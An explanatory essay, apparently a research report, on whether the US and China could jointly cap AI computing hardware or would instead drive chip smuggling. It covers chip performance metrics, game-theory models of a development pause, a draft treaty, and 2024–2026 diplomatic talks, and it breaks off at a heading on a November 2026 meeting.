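# US–China cooperation or a black market: restricting computer hardware that can run AI

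## The hardware, the ways to restrict it and the two predictions

Governments can try to limit artificial intelligence by limiting the computers it needs. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China discourages its own companies from buying American ones. Some researchers want the two countries to go much further and jointly cap the computing power that anyone in the world may gather without inspection. Sceptics expect rivalry to prevent such an agreement, and expect buyers who cannot get hardware legally to turn to smugglers or foreign manufacturers. Prosecutors and journalists have documented the smuggling of American chips into China, but the idea that Chinese processors will flow into countries that restrict their own hardware is still mostly conjecture.

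### Processors and accelerators

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in every computer. It has relatively few cores, each of which can quickly work through a long and varied list of instructions. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler units that perform the same arithmetic on different numbers at once. Drawing video game graphics requires this kind of arithmetic, and so does training a neural network. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used GPUs from the American company Nvidia to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in photographs. Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

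An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for this parallel arithmetic. Google's TPU, Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are all accelerators. GPUs were originally built for graphics, but Nvidia's data-centre models retain little of that function. In the main version of the H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, only 2 of the 66 processing clusters can handle graphics, according to Nvidia's technical description.

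Training takes thousands of accelerators because it requires so much arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs at best about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single one would need some 8,000 years. A hundred thousand of them would need a month at that peak rate, or two months at half of it, which is more realistic. Developers have reached such totals partly with faster chips and longer runs, but the largest share of the growth, about 40%, has come from using more chips, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

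Running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. The computer passes through the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) roughly once for each word it produces. Memory is often a tighter limit than computing speed. At 8 bits, a parameter takes up one byte, so a model with 70 billion parameters just fits into the 80 gigabytes of one H100, and bigger models need several. A model with a few billion parameters fits into an ordinary laptop and can run slowly on its CPU. Serving millions of customers still takes whole data centres, but each copy of the model needs only a few chips, and they need not be the best ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, efficiency-oriented alternatives can run models as well as Nvidia's top chips can, but training a frontier model takes thousands of those top chips.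 A limit on large clusters therefore restricts training but hardly affects someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

### How to measure a chip

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

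where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, and manufacturers' datasheets normally include it already. Some chips can skip zeros in the data and so double their nominal speed, a feature known as sparsity. The rule ignores that gain. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, hence 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplied by 8, that makes a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast and the operation twice as long, so the result is the same.

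The 2023 rule set its main threshold for data-centre chips at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's score. It named CPUs only in a separate entry with much lighter controls. Lawmakers and regulators can also count the total TPP in a whole building. A BIS rule of November 2026, summarised in National Law Review (2026), applies to data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

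Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate, without sparsity, by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The two measures usually agree, since speed tends to rise as bit length falls. Both rely on specifications on paper and leave out memory and the links between chips. Leaving these out can make a large difference. In Epoch AI's *AI chips* collection, an index that includes memory and communication shows the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

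### Why control is conceivable

Very few companies can make an advanced accelerator. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Most designers do not build their own chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that accelerators need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. After US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, it built up a partly separate supply chain, and it supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

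*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three physical reasons why computing power can be restricted, in addition to the concentrated supply chain. Large clusters draw so much electricity that they can be detected. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, unlike a published algorithm. Computing power is also easy to count. These reasons apply to accelerators in bulk, but much less to CPUs, which are already everywhere.

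Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because smuggling undermines them and partly because a policy that equates capability with hardware no longer fits AI. If so, both joint and American limits on chips are harder to justify.

### Three forms of restriction

| | Whom it restrains | Who enforces it | Who gains by evading it |
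|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Sellers, shippers and resellers, at home and abroad | The exporting country, which has no police where the goods end up | The foreign buyer and the middlemen, and often the buyer's government |
| Domestic restriction | A country's own residents | That country's police, customs and regulators | Residents who want the hardware and foreigners who sell it |
| Joint control | The participating governments and everyone under them | Each government at home, with checks on the others | A government that cheats while the others comply, and countries that stay outside |

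The American rules on chips for China are export controls. They are weak because the government best placed to catch the buyer has little reason to do so. China's pressure on its companies not to buy Nvidia's chips is a domestic restriction, but it is meant to build up Chinese suppliers rather than to limit AI.

Joint control is so far only a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest version. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of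 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at their peak rate would take almost exactly a year to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

A joint limit could eventually affect ordinary computers too. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year. At that pace, a job for 10,000 chips becomes a job for one chip in a little over eight years. They conclude that consumer machines would eventually become dangerous, doubt that anyone could monitor them, and propose restricting research on algorithms to prevent this. If governments did not or could not stop the research, maintaining a joint limit would put them under pressure to restrict hardware that people in their own countries own now.

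### Black markets and grey markets

Black-market trade is illegal where it takes place, while grey-market trade runs outside the maker's authorised channels but breaks no local law. A smuggled server can move from one market to the other. According to OODA Loop, lawyers told the Financial Times in 2025 that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China as long as someone pays the border tariffs, while whoever sells or sends them to China violates US regulations.

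Sellers can therefore offer the goods openly. In November 2026 a Washington Post correspondent asked for Nvidia's most advanced servers at the Huaqiangbei electronics market in Shenzhen. According to Tom's Hardware, one seller made a few calls and quoted around $3 million for an eight-chip B300 machine, five or six times the American price. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, notes that Chinese law does not forbid the sale. But the journalists could not confirm that the B300 servers were there and saw only lesser graphics cards, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*.

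Beijing's position is also somewhat less permissive than the lawyers' account implies. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the Chinese government restricts purchases of American AI chips but often knowingly ignores the imports. Under joint control, Beijing would have to stop tolerating them, and the same market stall would be a black market that Chinese police had reason to investigate. Today's trade is therefore a poor guide to how easy evasion would be if both governments opposed it.

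### Cooperation or a black market

The cooperation prediction is that Washington and Beijing would coordinate because both fear the same dangers. Scher and colleagues reason that a dangerous system would threaten everyone, whoever built it, so neither power can protect itself alone. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both paused without enforcement elsewhere, a third party might catch up in a couple of years. Together, the two countries could draw in or pressure nearly everyone else. But the prediction depends on their shared fear, and Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, sees no reason why either country would accept a subordinate position, and so expects either a continuing race or a deal with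 the same limits for both.

The black-market prediction is that the governments would act separately and restricted buyers would turn to foreign processors. Businesses raised similar concerns early on in comments on the American rules. One argued that broad jurisdiction over minor components drives foreign partners to design US technology out of their products. Another pointed out that the rules were unilateral and asked for licences wherever non-American suppliers could provide a substitute. BIS declined to narrow the rules but promised to watch for such trends. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long complained that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but officials without that interest share part of the worry. Fortune also quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling reporters that the United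 States does not want Huawei to have a "digital Belt and Road".

Some Chinese buyers have turned to domestic chips. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. Within days, the White House adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting it in favour of domestic chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that by April 2026 a crackdown on smuggling had doubled some server prices in China, and some of the country's biggest technology firms were scrambling for Huawei's chips.

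However, programmers have built on Nvidia's CUDA software platform for nearly two decades, and Just Security describes the resulting lock-in as a reason why AI companies stay with American hardware. Purchases from the Shenzhen traders also suggest a preference for Nvidia. One seller said that the customers include Russians and Iranians, who also face American controls. They had travelled to China and bought Nvidia hardware there.

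A Chinese company that buys processors from Huawei is making a lawful purchase at home. A black market in Chinese processors could develop only if some country restricted what its own residents may own, and if Chinese manufacturers had spare chips that those residents preferred to smuggled American ones.

The two predictions are compatible. Scher and colleagues propose cooperation but expect some people to smuggle chips out of the monitored system, and their plan includes export controls against countries that stay outside it. A joint cap would also make unmonitored chips scarcer and more expensive, and so more profitable to smuggle. Both predictions could fail if governments loosened their limits.

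Evidence on cooperation has to come from the agreements the two governments have signed with each other, the restrictions each has imposed alone, the results of earlier controls on computers and other goods, and tests of whether inspectors could find hidden chips. Such tests matter because a government that cannot check its rival has little reason to bind itself. Strategic theory can add the conditions under which a bargain would hold. For the black market, court cases can establish that smuggling routes exist, estimates of volume can show how much they carry, and data on the speed and output of Chinese processors can show whether those processors would be worth smuggling. The many cases of American chips entering China are direct evidence that evading controls is profitable, but only indirect evidence that Chinese chips would be smuggled out.

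## When a joint US–China limit on chips would hold in theory

No court or police force can make the United States and China keep an agreement, so a joint limit on chips would last only while each government preferred keeping it to breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when they would. In the simplest model, each of two countries can pause its development of more powerful AI or race ahead, and neither knows for certain what the other is doing.

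### The compliance condition

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes. The table shows one country's values, and the other country's mirror them.

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan builds these figures from assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which goes entirely to the racer if only one country races and is otherwise split equally. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The values are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the figures for survival and control.

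Each country does better by racing, whether the other pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or races (1.0 rather than 0.6). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

Monitoring can change the outcome. Suppose one country cheats while the other complies. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both fall back to 1.0, which costs the cheat 1.5 compared with complying. If nobody finds out in time, the cheat gains 0.7. Complying is the better choice when

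p × L > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of detection in time, L is the loss if detected and G is the gain from cheating undetected. Rearranged, p must exceed G / (G + L), which here is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. The required chance is always below 100% as long as detection costs the cheat something. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), use the same reasoning against people who think an agreement would need near-perfect verification. Since a race is so dangerous, they argue, L is large and even patchy verification could be enough.

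But at the 32% threshold for deterrence, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of getting away with it. A government that believes a single violation could kill everyone would want much better odds. By Gan's formula, cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what either country in the example would agree to pay for.

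### How much each side has to fear

The losses and gains in the condition depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. If all the catastrophe probabilities in Gan's example are set to zero, a country gains 1.4 by cheating undetected and loses only 0.6 if it is caught, so the required chance of detection rises from 32% to 70%. The example also favors cooperation by leaving out the economic benefits that both countries might get from better AI. With those included, two governments that did not fear a catastrophe could well prefer the race.

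With enough fear, the temptation to cheat disappears. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares doing nothing, worth 0, with building superintelligence while the rival pauses. The builder wins W if its system does as intended and loses D if it does not. Building alone stops being attractive once the chance of disaster exceeds

1 / (1 + D/W)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Neither side wants to cheat on an agreement, but each needs assurance that the other has stopped.

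The ratio of D to W depends on values as much as on evidence. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see the prize as enormous.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in ability between the countries. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they express the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning. With equal rivals, a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give three zones:

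- Below about 1.6, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- Above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does.

If losing the race still left a country with 30% of the winner's prize, the lower boundary would fall to about 0.8. A gap between the rivals makes only the laggard harder to persuade. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both race, it prefers a joint pause however mild the catastrophe, because the pause preserves its lead. The laggard agrees only if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 3.6. Below that level, it has a reason to race while the leader holds back. If China is about six months behind, it is the country that would need persuading.

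Other models support the same general conclusion. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds that countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, and that cooperation becomes more stable when they do not. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also finds that shared existential risks could support cooperation. None of these models can establish how afraid the two governments are. Roussel and colleagues think fear is rising, but they rely mostly on researchers' open letters, American opinion polls and new safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what the leadership in Beijing thinks.

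An agreement can also fail if governments fear a race too much. In a scenario where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, Gan finds that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme. The threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause could eventually reduce the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible again. Until then, the agreement would need another punishment, such as sanctions or sabotage.

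### Why time works against a pause

Detection helps only if it leaves time to respond. Gan imagines a leader and a follower six months behind it, both of which have paused. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it complied for two years and then secretly resumed, it would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap had not changed. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after two years the follower would have 16 times as much available.

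As the time to respond shrinks, deterrence takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last at least until month 31.8, but at double the cost the countries would never sign. The agreement would end at month 10.9 if responses took two months longer or if computing power doubled every three months. Rivals with similar computing power have even less time to respond. A follower with as much as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start and would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

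These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they do not forecast how long a treaty would last. Chip production makes a treaty less stable over time, so a pause on training that leaves the factories running weakens every month. A limit on new chips would slow the decline. A five-year freeze, such as the one from 2035 to 2040 in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", would need such a limit, much cheaper monitoring or another safeguard.

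*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning. According to the paper, leaving an agreement based on verification might be easy, but the defector would struggle to build a large lead, so it would have less reason to leave.

### Third countries and one-sided limits

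If the United States alone capped the number of accelerators a company could own, American companies would still want as much computing power. They could build data centres in a country without a cap, or rent chips there remotely, and chipmakers with unsold stock would welcome the orders. Smaller buyers with no foreign branch would face higher prices at home than abroad, so someone could profit by bringing chips into the country. Much of the AI would still get built, beyond the US government's reach.

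A one-sided limit could increase the danger. Gan simulates a domestic rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk gets too high. The rule lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But with an unrestrained rival, the chance that either country causes one rises from 80% to 97%, because the rule slows the leader just when both countries' systems are most dangerous and gives the rival time to catch up.

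A US–China agreement would close off the largest alternative market for buyers in either country, but third countries would remain outside it. They would gain more from racing once the US and China had stopped. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a stable pause less likely, though they model only two. The US and China could either make compliance worthwhile for each outsider or deny outsiders the hardware.

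### The draft agreement

The fifteen-article draft by Scher and colleagues combines the two approaches by offering supervised chips to members and denying chips to everyone else.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus, so each country has a veto. A technical body under a director-general does the daily work. In an emergency it can lower the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries may join the agreement, but the council can amend it without their consent.

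**Training.** Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

**Existing chips.** Within 120 days, members move every cluster above 16 H100e into declared facilities or put it under monitoring where it stands. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, which almost no private person would spend. It would also be slow, taking a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ at a realistic half of peak speed. They expect to register clusters of 10,000 H100e on the first day and clusters of 100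 by about day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year, after the treaty's own deadline.

**New chips.** Inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Any factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and the council may also cap total annual production, which would slow Gan's clock. Members refuse by default to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. They also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which would include modern CPUs, but they could trade CPUs freely among themselves.

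Members restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They also restrict research on better AI chips and on training methods that spread a job across many small sites.

**Checking and enforcement.** Inspectors, cameras and power measurements show what the declared chips are doing, and operators must switch off chips that nobody can verify. The council can order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. Members can respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks, seizure or military strikes on AI facilities. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and give up its large clusters.

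The draft's enforcement rules are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that most need to be restrained. The council must reach consensus to order an inspection or to find that a member has broken the agreement, so either country could block both an inspection on its own soil and a finding against itself. Each country's chance of detecting a violation by the other would therefore depend mainly on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, both of which the draft protects. Any member with credible evidence may act without the council's prior approval, but an attack by one superpower on a data centre in the other could start a war. The draft's threats are therefore much more believable against a small country than against either superpower.

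Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is absent, but they sketch a gradual route that starts with making joint declarations, tracking hardware and exchanging information. Binding limits would come later, once the two governments have tested their verification methods.

### The falling threshold

The limit of 16 H100e would become ineffective if people learned to do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year. This is the lowest estimate in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), where the highest is sixtyfold. Barnett is also a co-author of the draft. The table shows how much hardware would do the work that takes 16 H100e today, in the same time.

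| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 H100e | 1.8 H100e | 0.6 H100e |
| 6-fold | 2.7 H100e | 0.4 H100e | 0.07 H100e |
| 60-fold | 0.3 H100e | 0.004 H100e | 0.00007 H100e |

If the requirement falls threefold each year, it will be 27 times smaller after three years, and one H100 would be more than enough. At a sixfold rate, it would be 216 times smaller, and a gaming computer would be fast enough. Limits on training would weaken in the same way. After three years of threefold gains, a training run of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would produce what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. With sixfold gains, 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would be enough, which is below the level at which anyone has to report a run.

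The calculation counts only arithmetic, not memory. A gaming card has much less memory than an H100, so a job might not fit on it even if the card were fast enough. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible remedy. The calculation also assumes that improvements continue at the old rate, which a successful ban on research would prevent, and that they work equally well on small machines.

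### Consumer machines or research

If the thresholds kept falling, governments would have to choose between accepting more dangerous AI and controlling ordinary computers. The argument for control is that limiting only data centres would no longer work, because people could train dangerous models on exempt home computers. Barnett concludes that governing AI through hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

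Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumer machines would be morally undesirable even if it worked, and they understandably doubt that it would. They expect the search to become difficult below about 100 chips, and a search for single processors would have to reach into homes, schools and offices. Almost everyone affected would be using their machine for something harmless.

Scher and colleagues' alternative, a restriction on research, would affect far fewer people. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Authorities could interview them, track where they work and reward whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they accept it here because AI improves through both hardware and algorithms. If only one were limited, progress in the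 other could make up the difference.

The numbers are less reassuring if important ideas come from elsewhere. By the same estimate, millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach might need only a few researchers and common hardware. Controls on human researchers would also be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves. So a research ban would only postpone the decision about whether to restrict consumer machines, which could create a black market in ordinary processors.

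### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments that see no need for restraint today could still impose it later. Smuggling is one way they could lose that chance. A smuggled chip leaves few formal records, so inspectors who work from sales and shipping documents may never learn that it exists. The absolute number of chips that escape supervision matters more than their share of the total. By the draft's figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, even if millions of other chips were supervised.

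Governments could hide chips too. If they expected a ban, they might stockpile hardware or keep it in military data centres closed to foreigners. They would see a ban coming during negotiations, so a long public debate about a limit could encourage the hoarding that makes the limit unenforceable.

Refusing inspection could do as much harm as cheating, because a government that registered every chip honestly might still fail to convince its rival. Barnett classes refusal as reversible, since leaders can change their minds, whereas hidden or widely scattered hardware is hard to recover. Better algorithms are almost impossible to take back. So are dangerous models once they are trained, because a model is a file that anyone can copy and running it takes only a few chips.

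Barnett recommends acting early by building location checks into new chips, steering small customers towards rented computing power, fighting smuggling and keeping chipmaking concentrated. For the last of these, Barnett suggests export controls on manufacturing equipment, but they could have the opposite effect, since Huawei's partly separate supply chain grew out of earlier controls. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. That uncertainty supports early precautions, but it also means nobody can show that the chance to limit chips is about to disappear.

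### Objections and replies

Cheating is the most obvious objection. Scher and colleagues reply that large data centres are hard to hide, that secret projects need many people who might talk, and that each power would check the other independently. They still list secret state projects among the ways the agreement might fail. Under the compliance condition, occasional cheating is tolerable if detection is likely enough to discourage most of it. But Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence anywhere could end humanity, and on that view discouraging most cheating is not enough.

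Some governments would object to foreign inspectors and to rules written by the US and China. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites and notes that nuclear rivals have accepted inspections before. According to the draft, reluctant countries would join to get access to chips or because of economic pressure. Those incentives may explain why a weak state would sign, but they explain less well why India or France would accept a treaty that two other countries could rewrite.

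The same machinery could help a government spy on its own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their main reply is that uncontrolled development would be worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That argument persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone who thinks it distant or impossible would see new surveillance with little benefit.

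The lost benefits are also real, and the draft lists them among its costs. It would let people go on using existing models and would exempt safe applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But its limits on chip research could slow down ordinary electronics, because smartphone chips are made with some of the same processes as AI chips, and a ban on improving those processes would affect both.

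American critics would add that the agreement gives away their country's lead. Scher and colleagues concede that it does and argue that a race would be worse for everyone, including the winner. In Gan's model a joint pause preserves the gap in ability, but the leader has less and less time to react if the follower cheats. Washington would therefore give up the chance to extend its lead in return for China's restraint, which would be worth less the longer Washington took to discover a violation.

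## What the two governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to hold talks about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. American officials say the two presidents have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these commitments limits hardware, and neither government has published a way to check whether the other is keeping them.

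The evidence for these commitments varies in strength. None of the 2026 summits led to a signed agreement on AI. Each government published its own cleared summary, and officials then described the meetings in interviews, where they could go further than the written text. The two governments very probably agreed on any commitment that appears in both summaries, but if only one side's officials mention a commitment, the other side may remember it differently or not feel bound by it.

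In September 2026, the White House announced that both presidents would call the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, but the Chinese text still called it AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Best evidence | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Accounts from each side | No agreement |
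| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Statements by both presidents | Not covered |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan to start a dialogue | Remarks by officials of both countries | Not on the agenda |
| New York, September 2026 | First round of the dialogue | Remarks by officials of both countries | Not on the agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | Further dialogue and an incident channel | Matching texts from both governments | Not in the AI passages |
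| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Remarks by American officials | Not in the Chinese summary |

### The talks of 2024

The Geneva meeting went badly because the two governments sent different kinds of people. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the conversation drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade. Two years after the meeting, they urged the governments to restart the dialogue.

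In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government thought the policy was in its own interest, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only when and where to announce it.

We can infer little from the two governments' promise not to let software launch nuclear weapons about whether they could agree to limit chips. Either government would gain almost nothing by secretly breaking that promise, so it can hold without inspectors. But a government that secretly kept extra chips under a joint cap could gain a lead in AI, so its rival would want to check.

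### Beijing, May 2026

Talks resumed after a scare about hacking. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could protect their systems. None were Chinese, and the company's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the push for new talks.

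Trump visited Beijing the following month. The governments had discussed a framework for governing AI but did not sign one, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). Export controls on chips were not on the agenda, even though a dispute over hardware was unresolved. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, but no chips had shipped.

After the summit, Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Only the American account specified a subject for the talks. It was an easy subject to agree on, since neither government wants criminals to have such models and neither would have to give up any computing power.

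### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue began in New York on 20 September, just before Xi's state visit. Bessent proposed that the countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, and the negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda (Caixin, *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑*, 2026).

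China's commerce ministry described this meeting as the first AI dialogue and said it took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American delegation and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese one. Both men also negotiate over tariffs and minerals, so they have the authority to make a deal. But a trade dispute could easily disrupt their work on AI.

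The summit that followed produced the best-documented commitments so far. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council texts side by side. Both texts establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents. They use different names for the technology, and the White House promised the next exchange "by November" while the State Council promised it "in November".

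Neither government has explained how the channel will work. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Such a line can prevent a misunderstanding if both sides choose to use it, but it cannot reveal an accident that one side wants to hide.

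The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Trump did not go to the summit seeking limits on AI. He wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said publicly that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with Trump's position as long as nobody specifies what that control would require.

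The governments also disagree about where any rules should be made. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A joint cap on chips would need inspectors with access to American data centres, so it would face opposition in Washington even if Beijing proposed it.

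### Shenzhen, November 2026

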